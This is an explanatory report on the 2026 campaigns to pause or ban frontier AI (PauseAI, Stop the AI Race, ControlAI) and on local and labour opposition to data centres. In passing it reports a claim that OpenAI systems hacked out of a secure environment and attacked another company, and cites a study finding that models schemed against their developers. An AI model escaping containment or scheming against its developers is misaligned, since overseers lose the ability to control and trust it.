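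This argument assumes that the agency could tell a safe system from one that only looked safe, even under pressure to approve it from companies and governments with a great deal to gain. Anyone who doubts that has a reason to prefer a ban. The coalition veto would help somewhat by giving worried countries another way to refuse, but they would be judging the same uncertain evidence.

PauseAI argues against relying on companies because of the incentives they face. A developer that neglects safety puts everyone at risk but keeps most of the gains from moving fast. A voluntary promise does little to change that, and a company can take it back. For example, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development from its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Trazzi, 2026, *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*). A treaty would also bind companies that never made a promise.

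People inside AI companies increasingly agree that no company can stop alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

A treaty is much harder to get than a promise, and PauseAI US treats its demand partly as an opening bid. "If we fall short and get strong regulation, that's still a better world," the group says. It also campaigns for federal and state safeguards on frontier AI, which don't require China's agreement.

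### The federation and PauseAI US

Maxime Fournes, who spent about ten years working in deep learning, has run the international body since December 2025. Meindertsma, the founder, sits on its board. National chapters adopt a common charter, message and code of conduct, but otherwise run their own affairs. They lobby and do media work in their own countries, mostly with volunteers, and can apply to the international body for small grants. If a chapter departs from the common rules, the international body can withdraw the chapter's right to use the PauseAI name.

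PauseAI US is outside this structure. Elmore founded it after the 2023 open letter because she saw an approach that nobody was trying, she wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*. PauseAI US also wants a treaty and works through the media, local groups and lobbying by ordinary constituents. A recruitment notice, *Local Group Leader*, lists it as active in 20 American cities.

### What volunteers do

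Someone from the international body's onboarding team calls a new volunteer one-on-one and asks them to help a local group, start one or join a working team. The smallest job is emailing a politician, which takes under a minute with PauseAI's online tool. PauseAI US's *Volunteer Opportunity* asks people who lead local groups for 5 to 15 hours a week to recruit people, collect petition signatures and meet elected officials.

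PauseAI tells its supporters that "every volunteer can become an amateur lobbyist." The group thinks that politicians who accept its argument often still lack a political reason to act. At its conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. She is only one politician, and such a request can be a polite way of putting campaigners off. But if many legislators are in her position, letters from voters could matter more than another expert briefing.

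PauseAI US held its PauseCon conference in Washington from April 11 to 14, 2026. According to the group's *PauseCon US*, the plan was to train volunteers in lobbying, send them to their own House and Senate offices, and finish with the group's largest demonstration yet, outside the Capitol. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, one participant admired local organizers who had approached people at festivals and kept going back to their representatives. The participant also found PauseAI's strategy more reasonable than expected, though people who travel to an activist conference tend to be sympathetic already. The timing was bad for the organizers because the conference began the day after the attack on Sam Altman's home, and the suspect had posted on PauseAI's Discord server.

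PauseAI has held larger protests outside the United States. On February 28, 2026, its British chapter and other groups led more than 300 people from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026). They wanted the companies' chief executives to publicly support a pause, as a first step toward binding international rules. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that Fournes told the marchers they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

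PauseAI wants these wider alliances but also wants to keep the focus on catastrophic risk. It ran a campaign across its chapters called "AI is not just coming for your job", which used worries about employment to start a conversation about extinction. This approach may bring in many more people, though some may join and stay because they are worried about their jobs.

PauseAI's rules require protesters to do more than obey the law. Protesters must avoid verbal and physical aggression, follow police instructions that don't conflict with their rights or safety, and report anyone who breaks the code. A volunteer who peacefully refused a lawful order to move away from a door would therefore be breaking the rules. PauseAI's leaders have also written that radical activists help the wider cause by making new demands thinkable, but they don't want their own members to take that role and won't ally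 with anyone they expect to encourage violence.

### Stop the AI Race

Michaël Trazzi, the filmmaker who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, founded Stop the AI Race. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would be open to pausing if others did too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said there that he would work something out if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. Trazzi's goal was to turn remarks like these into public commitments, a smaller step than a treaty.

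On March 21, 2026, Trazzi's coalition, Stop The AI Race, marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. It had promised a nonviolent march and wanted each chief executive to commit to a conditional global pause, with independent auditors checking compliance. Trazzi had expected about 140 people, and nearly 200 came. The announced coalition included Nate Soares, coauthor of the book on superintelligence, David Krueger of Evitable, and people from PauseAI.

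A health workers' union endorsed the second march, on July 11. Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups, and this time he included China, as well as the other companies, in the condition. He quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half of the participants came from the AI safety community and half from groups such as opponents of data centers. Sloan, the marcher whose report set out the narrow demand, wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general.

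The companies' response fell short of what the marchers wanted. Before the July march, Trazzi was still asking for commitments, and he complained that a chief executive who "expects" to do something hasn't committed to it. Later that month the "Pacing the Frontier" petition came out, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that its signatories included chief executives. Altman also said he had discussed the need to slow down. This was a considerable change in what company leaders would say in public, but they were asking the government to act, not promising to stop if their rivals did. It is also unclear how much the marches contributed to the change, because that summer's leaps in AI capabilities had alarmed many people inside the companies.

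In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted one insider who thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

Trazzi then took his demand to local government. For a later march, he asked San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city, because the federal government had not responded to the companies' calls. A city order could embarrass the companies, but they could move the work elsewhere. Some of Stop the AI Race's protests were small. On September 17, about two dozen people rallied outside Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). In October, the group was a partner in Irreplaceable's walkout, which demanded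 a freeze that did not depend on what other companies did.

### Why a conditional promise is cheap

Suppose only two companies, A and B, can build frontier AI, and each can continue or stop. The numbers below are invented. They show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both its profits and its share of the danger.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
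| A continues | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Whatever B does, A does better by continuing. It gets 10 instead of 6 if B stops, and 4 instead of 0 if B continues. The same is true for B. So both continue and get 4 each, although both would prefer to stop together and get 6 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If A stops alone, its payoff falls from 4 to 0. If A promises to stop only if B credibly does the same, and B refuses, A continues and still gets 4. If B makes the same promise, both stop and get 6. In this example, the promise can help A and can't hurt it.

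This also answers part of a common complaint about the July petition. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the companies, "They could just stop," as The Next Web reported. A company could stop alone, but it would give up its position without ending the race. The complaint is much stronger against a company that won't make the conditional promise. Such a company may doubt that others would keep their word, or it may prefer racing to everyone stopping. If A valued stopping together at only 3, it would have no reason to promise.

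The promise doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. Once both companies have stopped, A could train in secret. Suppose it gets 10 until B notices, and then both go back to racing and get 4 each. A gains by cheating if it can hide the training for more than a third of the period. Auditors therefore have to be honest and catch cheating quickly, and they have to catch it even sooner if a short secret lead would give A a lasting advantage.

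Each additional company makes agreement harder, because any one of them can prevent the pause by refusing. If five companies each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree would be about 33%. The real odds could be better, since each promise might make the next one easier to get, or much worse once Chinese companies are included. Discussing the July petition, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. A conditional promise would protect the American companies if China didn't wait, but it wouldn't produce a pause in that case.

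The marchers' one-sentence demand also leaves open which labs count as "major", who decides whether a rival has credibly stopped, and when labs may start again. Competitors who agree to hold back products might also face antitrust problems. A treaty could settle these questions and bind companies that refused to commit, but governments would then be tempted, as companies are now, to wait for others to stop first.

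## ControlAI's campaign to have legislators ban superintelligence

ControlAI wants every country to ban the development of superintelligence. Its staff meet legislators privately, one at a time, and then ask them to take a public position on the danger.

### The law ControlAI wants

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", and warns that it could arrive before 2030. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* uses a stricter definition, under which the term means systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A court would struggle to apply either definition, and by the time a system clearly met one of them, the ban would already have failed to prevent its creation.

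ControlAI therefore wants to restrict the steps that lead to superintelligence as well. It asks each country to adopt four policies:

- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence
- a prohibition on dangerous capabilities that could lead to it, such as hacking and automated AI research
- a requirement that companies show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities
- a licensing system for advanced AI development

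The prohibition on dangerous capabilities would probably have the most immediate effect. Connor Leahy, who directs ControlAI's work in the United States, told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that AI systems at OpenAI had recently hacked their way out of a secure environment and attacked another company. If he is right, a law against AI that can hack would restrict models that companies already have. ControlAI's full list is much closer to PauseAI's demand than the slogan "Ban superintelligence" suggests, since the slogan sounds like a rule about future AI.

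Leahy wants governments to make building superintelligence a crime, "the same way that it is illegal to build a nuclear bomb". A law against superintelligence would be harder to write, though, because people agree less about what superintelligence is than about what a nuclear bomb is.

ControlAI expects countries to pass their own laws first. A large enough group of these countries would then agree on international rules and enforce them with inspections and sanctions, as governments do to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

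### The case for telling lawmakers plainly

ControlAI's best argument is that most lawmakers have never heard the extinction risk explained plainly, and that many act once they have. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, calls this the "awareness gap" in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026). He argues that no government will make the real sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence unless its leaders understand why they should.

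The evidence comes mainly from Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser who met more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. García Martínez (2025) writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mostly knew it from using ChatGPT for small tasks such as drafting a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in the office has time to read about AI. Several MPs told her that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

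In a 2026 assessment of ControlAI posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a coauthor counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind met ministers at the technology department 37 times, more than all non-industry groups combined. The counts show whom ministers were hearing from, but they aren't evidence of improper behavior, since meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

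Some people in power were already aware of the risk, though. In early 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, publicly warned that losing control of AGI would be catastrophic, and García Martínez quoted him in her briefings. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported on a US House hearing at which Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. These examples suggest that awareness is lowest among ordinary legislators who don't work on technology, the group ControlAI mostly approaches.

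### How a briefing works

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. The plan is to design policies against superintelligence, then inform everyone with a part in the democratic process and ask each of them to take a position. This includes officials, journalists and civil society groups, but ControlAI has so far focused mostly on legislators. The group treats the work like a sales funnel. It cold-emails a legislator, gives a briefing, then asks in turn for a signature, a public statement and action in parliament.

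García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, but this was slow. Emailing strangers worked better than she expected, as long as she kept following up. At the end of each 45-minute meeting, she tried to remember to ask which colleague she should see next.

She opens by handing lawmakers the May 2023 statement on extinction risk and letting them read the names of the scientists and chief executives who signed it. Sometimes a lawmaker remarks, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She doesn't start by telling them herself that AI could cause extinction, because they would ask how, and a campaigner has little authority on the question. After they have read the statement, she explains that developers grow AI from data rather than writing it line by line, and that they understand little of what goes on inside it. She also cites a study by the testing organization Apollo Research,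 which found that leading models could scheme against their developers in experiments.

ControlAI ends its pitch by comparing AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry its load, and drug companies have to test a medicine before selling it, so ControlAI argues that AI developers should have to show that their systems are safe. In a YouGov poll it commissioned, 87% of Britons agreed.

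This is an effective way to start the conversation, and its facts are accurate. But the 2023 statement did not call for the ban ControlAI wants. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and several of them run the companies that are trying to build superintelligence.

Some lawmakers also suspected chief executives of exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investors. García Martínez answers that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian assured García Martínez that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. She suggests asking such people whether boards always prevent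 harm. That is a fair question, but the fact that boards can fail doesn't establish that a ban is the right remedy.

### What a signature commits a legislator to

The British statement is four sentences long. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contrasts useful specialized AI with superintelligence, which it says "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

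Legislators who sign the statement endorse binding regulation, which could mean anything from compulsory safety tests to a prohibition. The statement does not call for a ban or a pause. Signing it does not legally bind legislators or commit them to vote for a particular bill. A signatory could oppose every policy on ControlAI's list without contradicting the statement.

Signatories only report what other people have said about extinction. But they commit themselves to a claim about security, worded with "would" rather than "could", that a politician might have to defend in an interview. The demand for regulation is safer to endorse. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep that promise. lgonza and the coauthor rate the statement as demanding for a parliamentarian to sign, which seems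 right for the sentence about security but less so for the rest.

ControlAI usually describes the signatories accurately, as lawmakers who recognize superintelligence as a threat to national security. Its home page, however, lists them below a headline about prohibiting superintelligence, so a visitor could easily conclude that all of them support a ban.

A signature still has some value because it puts a politician's concern on the record, where voters and journalists can bring it up later, and gives ControlAI a reason to return with a larger request. By May 2026, lgonza and the coauthor had counted 20 public statements on extinction risk that resulted from the briefings.

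### The British numbers

ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. It had more than 20 supporters in under three months and 125 by May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About three of its staff worked on this full time.

| Date | Supporters | Briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 1 in 3 of those briefed | 70+ UK parliamentarians |
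| March 2026 | 110+ in the UK | 279 lawmakers in all countries |
| May 5, 2026 | 125 in the UK | 160+ UK meetings |
| August 2026 | 125+ in the UK, 30+ in Canada | 400+ lawmakers in the UK, US, Canada and Germany |

The share of people who signed after a briefing rose from about a third to 48.5%. ControlAI improved its pitch with practice, and each new signature made the next easier to get, but AI was also in the news much more by 2026. The rate excludes people who already supported the campaign when their meeting began. At that rate, 160 meetings would yield about 78 of the 125 signatures, so roughly 45 people probably signed by email or before their briefing started.

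Meeting every member of Parliament would not get half of them to sign, because politicians who accept a 45-minute meeting about the dangers of AI are likely to be more curious or worried than those who ignore the email. The total number of supporters on ControlAI's site hardly changed between May and August. The politicians who were easiest to persuade may have already signed, or the staff may have turned to other work.

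The list is politically broad. It includes Viscount Camrose, a Conservative peer and former minister for AI; the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds; and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and Sir Desmond Swayne, from the right of the Conservatives, also signed.

lgonza and the coauthor compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and found it among the fastest, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose all of this.

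ControlAI's figures look less impressive if one counts only MPs. Of its 125 supporters, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. That leaves about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons, gained at a rate of about 35 a year. Zero Hour, a small climate campaign, also averaged about 35 MPs a year, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, won the support of 87 MPs in a year. Both had an easier start because politicians already knew their issues well. Most MPs had barely heard of ControlAI's subject, so matching the rate of an established climate campaign is still a good result.

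### From signatures to bills

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. On March 18, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which he had drafted with ControlAI's input, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI models in an emergency, such as one that threatened critical infrastructure or large-scale loss of life. Eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored it. The Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza and a coauthor published their assessment.

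The amendment would let a minister shut down AI systems that have already gone wrong, but it would not ban anything. ControlAI itself says no one could control a superintelligence by that point, so the power would be more useful against weaker systems.

Sobel went further in September by introducing a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers bills with that aim in both Britain and the United States. Sobel's is a private member's bill, which means the government did not introduce it, and few such bills become law.

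ControlAI also involves ordinary citizens in its campaign. Its *How to Help* offers a template email they can use to describe the risks to their representatives and demand legislation. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages.

The messages have directly produced few signatures, at least in Britain. Supporters there sent more than 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. About half of briefings produce a signature. But an email costs ControlAI almost nothing, and some may have made politicians more willing to accept a meeting.

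### The quarrel with the AI safety establishment

ControlAI believes lawmakers had heard so little because many of the people who knew about the danger chose not to tell them. In *Designing the DIP*, it accuses much of the AI safety field of discussing extinction among insiders while playing it down to governments and the public. One example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential technical paper by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others. The paper does not mention extinction, although ControlAI notes that both men discussed the subject at length in less public places.

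Its main target is Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. ControlAI argues that Open Philanthropy expected superintelligence soon and helped its allies get influential jobs at AI companies and in government so that "responsible" people would build it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organization, took a seat on OpenAI's board in connection with a grant. He later joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. ControlAI calls the strategy undemocratic because a small group decides who counts as responsible without asking voters.

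ControlAI also criticizes METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. ControlAI argues that even if the tests worked perfectly, a company could ignore the results. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but ControlAI depends on them too. The Apollo Research study that García Martínez shows to lawmakers is a test of this kind, and she would have much less evidence without such studies.

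The charge of secrecy was more accurate in the past than it is now. Amodei signed the 2023 public statement with which ControlAI now opens its briefings, and by 2026 much of the field was trying to reach a mass audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) described safety groups training video creators and paying for their work, after a decade in which donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars mostly on reaching elites.

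Coefficient Giving declined to comment for that article. Amodei has made an argument that could serve as a reply to ControlAI, though he may not have had the group in mind. He thinks governments should start with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, which would give them the evidence to write stricter rules later. He argues that strict rules written too early could turn into "safety theater" and be hard to undo. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that Amodei expects powerful AI within a year or two, which leaves little time to gather evidence first. Time is also short for ControlAI, whose plan needs many countries to pass laws and then agree on a treaty, perhaps all before 2030. After 16 months in Britain, it had an amendment that the Commons had not debated.

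This dispute stems from a disagreement about whether anyone can stop superintelligence. If a ban is possible, helping a company build superintelligence more carefully makes the ban harder to get, but if it isn't, those who refuse to work with the companies give up any influence they might have over how it is built. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, partly agrees with ControlAI. He told the Inquirer that safety advocates weren't trying to help the companies, but that many risked being "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

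### Expansion in the United States

In early 2025, ControlAI submitted its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) to the White House, listing its work on superintelligence and its earlier campaigns on deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act. It began briefing Congress in mid-2025, with the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee.

British signatures helped ControlAI start its campaigns in the United States, Canada and Germany, where it could tell lawmakers that dozens of British politicians from several parties had already signed. In Britain it had started with no supporters. The method seems to work abroad, at least for getting meetings. One employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, which led to several parliamentary hearings. ControlAI has also started a Canadian campaign that explicitly calls for prohibiting superintelligence, a stronger demand than the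 one in the British statement.

In April 2026, ControlAI advertised for one of its first American employees. The job, described in *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026), was at its Washington office and involved persuading Republicans and national security officials. Applicants needed no technical knowledge but had to be able to tolerate hearing "no" dozens of times. The American branch is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can make lobbying its main activity.

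By June, ControlAI had given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff. Most attendees were probably staff, since as of May ControlAI had met personally with 18 members, about 3% of Congress, and with staff from more than 90 offices. These meetings matter because staff do much of the work on legislation, but an aide can't commit a member to anything. Supporters had also sent over 195,000 messages to elected officials, and ControlAI was setting up local "Citizens Chapters" where supporters could meet.

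Leahy is the public face of this work. He has testified before Congress, and he told Democracy Now! that lack of awareness was still the biggest obstacle, because most people he talked to in Congress had not heard about the issue. He is blunter than the briefings. When the interviewers mentioned that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", he dismissed all such company ratings as marketing. Companies do have reasons to make their products look safe, but that doesn't easily explain why one would raise its own risk rating.

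ControlAI reaches the wider public mainly through other people's videos. Its own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total by April, according to the Inquirer, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. An episode of the science program SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million, though the host, Hank Green, said he leaned toward thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us". View counts are weak evidence of what audiences believed afterward. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

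By September, Congress had a bill with the same central aim, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as a proposal from leading progressives. Their sponsorship could make it harder for ControlAI to win over the Republicans it is courting.

ControlAI has kept its American demand narrow. It does not support a moratorium on new data centers, because halting construction in the United States would not stop a company or government elsewhere from building superintelligence. It differs in this from many of the Americans now protesting against AI, whose main complaint is a nearby data center.

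## Opposition over jobs, electricity and human autonomy

People who fight a data center or bargain with an employer over chatbots usually object to what AI companies are doing now. Most of their complaints would stand even if superintelligence were impossible or AI were proven safe. The sociologist Alex Hanna told Hayes (2026), in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, that companies use AI "as a cudgel against the working class". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, writes in its strategy *A Roadmap for Action*, "This is a fight about power, not progress." In this view, a few companies collect the profits and make the decisions, while other people lose work, pay higher bills and live under closer surveillance.

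### Jobs

In Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI*, an activist writes that companies are already replacing workers in data entry, customer service and administration. The activist argues that many of the jobs AI creates are bad ones, such as sorting hateful text for about $2 an hour in Kenya so that a chatbot can learn to avoid it. Employers may also use AI to monitor people who keep their jobs. Amazon tracks warehouse workers with AI-powered cameras and sets their pace by algorithm.

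The best evidence of job losses comes from payroll records. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues studied 4.6 million workers in 730 occupations, according to Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026), whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI, employment is shrinking by 3.8% a year. Five years at that rate would eliminate about 18% of those jobs. Among workers of all ages, employment has changed little so far, falling by 0.2% in a year in exposed jobs and growing by 0.1% in the least exposed.

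Other evidence is less alarming. By mid-2026, American unemployment had held at 4.3% for three months. To please investors, some chief executives blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI washing". The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes much of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work. This explanation is hard to separate from Brynjolfsson's because the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly desk jobs, which are also the easiest to do from home.

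*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, matched surveys of Danish workers with official employment records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours. But the study covered the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and unlike those, the best models can now do a day's programming unsupervised.

Opponents have good evidence that AI is making it harder for some young people to start a career, but not that it is already replacing workers on a large scale. But the unemployment rate is a poor test of their fear about the future, because it would rise only after people had lost their jobs.

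### Electricity bills

Data centers can raise household electricity bills in two main ways. Utilities may build power lines for them and charge all customers for the work. Data centers also compete with everyone else for a limited supply of power, which raises its price.

The second effect is clearest in PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated that existing and expected data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the second year's $14.7 billion cost, or about 63%.

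Suppose a household draws 2.5 kilowatts, or 0.0025 megawatts, when the grid is at its peak. Its share of this cost over a 30-day month would be:

- at the old price: 0.0025 × $28.92 × 30 = $2.17
- at the new price: 0.0025 × $269.92 × 30 = $20.24

The bill goes up by about $18 a month. If data centers account for 63% of the new charge, they cost this household about $13 a month, or $153 a year. Actual bills vary by area and contract, and some customers pay the increase later than others. The next two auctions ended at a price cap of about $330.

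Data centers don't raise bills everywhere. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a large new customer can lower everyone else's share. This works while the grid has power to spare, but prices can rise when it doesn't, as they did in PJM's auctions. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that data centers were paying their full share of costs at the time, but predicted that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

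Governments could fix this problem without slowing AI. In a 2026 proclamation, President Trump said technology companies "must pay for the full cost" of the energy and infrastructure their data centers need, and some companies have offered to cover rate increases. If companies cover these costs, one of the most popular arguments against data centers will be much weaker.

### Water

Bart and Amy Snyder, who farm in Wolcott, Indiana, learned that a developer planned to build a data center 300 yards from their home and that it would use more than 4 million gallons of water a day. Bart Snyder feared it would empty the pond where he fishes for bass, according to *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Miami Herald.

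The Wolcott project's 4 million gallons a day would equal the water use of about 13,000 American households, at about 300 gallons each. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all American data centers together directly used about 17.4 billion gallons in 2023, or 48 million a day, so the project alone would have used about a twelfth as much. Either it would have used far more water than most data centers, or the 4 million gallons was a maximum that it would rarely have reached.

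Platformer judged that critics have often overstated water use. Virginia's auditors found that most data centers there used no more water than a large office building, though a few used much more. But a national average can't be used to predict what will happen to the Snyders' aquifer. Developers can often save water by choosing a different cooling system, but the alternatives usually need more electricity.

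### Chatbots, surveillance and automated decisions

The third grievance is that AI takes choices away from people or influences people in ways they don't notice. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, began speaking against AI after he heard that a friend's relationship with an AI companion had nearly ended a marriage. He wants "common-sense regulation" rather than an end to AI.

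The most serious complaints about chatbots concern suicide. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, which his parents call a "suicide coach". Waging Nonviolence also cites an estimate that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot harms or helps. But a product that talks to so many vulnerable people can do serious damage even if it rarely fails, so the case for safeguards doesn't depend on knowing how many are harmed. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, and New York's protections followed in November.

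The campaign against surveillance is more organized. Flock Safety's cameras photograph passing cars and read their license plates, and police can search a network of more than 83,000 cameras. Texas police used the network to look for a woman who had had an abortion. Activists map the cameras and press city governments to drop them. According to Waging Nonviolence, 68 cities have rejected the system or canceled contracts.

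Automated decisions are harder to evaluate. UnitedHealth's nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. Patients' families have sued, alleging that the company used these estimates to cut off coverage and that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth says the software does not decide coverage. The reversal rate may overstate how often the software is wrong, because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and they probably include many of those with the strongest cases. But the low appeal rate supports the families' broader complaint, because most mistakes will never come to light if hardly anyone appeals.

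License plate readers and nH Predict don't need frontier AI, so a pause on training more powerful models would leave both in use.

### Local groups and unions

The opposition to data centers consists mostly of small local groups. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted 833 of them in 49 states by early 2026, about twice as many as before. They use the ordinary tools of local politics, such as zoning hearings, lawsuits and elections. The Snyders sued to stop the Wolcott project and funded a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported it. They are Republicans who support Trump, but Bart Snyder said he no longer cared about other people's affiliations: "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces."

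These groups have an advantage over PauseAI because a county board can reject a building but has no power over a training run. Their complaints are also concrete. Computer Weekly (2026) lists noise, falling property values, blackouts, tax breaks and the small number of permanent jobs. Sandy Bahr, who directs the Sierra Club's Grand Canyon chapter, said "doomers" was new among the many things people had called her over the years.

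Unions mostly bargain over how employers use AI. The best-known example is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which ended with a contract that gave writers some control over AI in their work. Some people who train AI are organizing too. In February 2025, 339 Kenyan data workers founded the Data Labelers Association.

Unions also work with consumer and environmental groups. In July 2025, more than 90 organizations launched a "People's AI Action Plan" to rival the Trump administration's plan, according to the AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation*. Amba Kak, one of the institute's directors, predicted that the government would answer questions about jobs, air, water or children with "But what about China?" In June 2026, tech workers and unions backed a new political committee, the Guardrails Alliance, to oppose the industry's election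 spending, according to Blavity.

### Humans First and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

Humans First is a conservative group that launched in early 2026. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a former leader of the Tea Party, the movement against taxes and government spending that began in 2009. She said the "monster of social media" and the failure to regulate it had inspired her to get involved, and called the fight over AI "the battle of our lifetime".

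The group has closer ties to the extinction campaigns than its politics suggest. It began as an offshoot of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In October 2026 it published an "America First AI Policy" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Export controls might slow Chinese AI companies, but an "America First" program could be hard to combine with the treaty PauseAI wants, which needs China's cooperation.

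Many of these groups supported *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, invited people to a private meeting in New Orleans and helped coordinate the text. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped draft the declaration. She told The Verge (2026) that her union and the institute had been on "parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

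The coalition published the declaration on March 4, 2026. Its supporters ranged from progressives to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The declaration's 34 principles cover human control, concentrated power, human experience, individual liberty and corporate accountability. It would deny AI systems legal personhood, require labels on AI-generated content and make executives criminally liable when their products cause serious harm.

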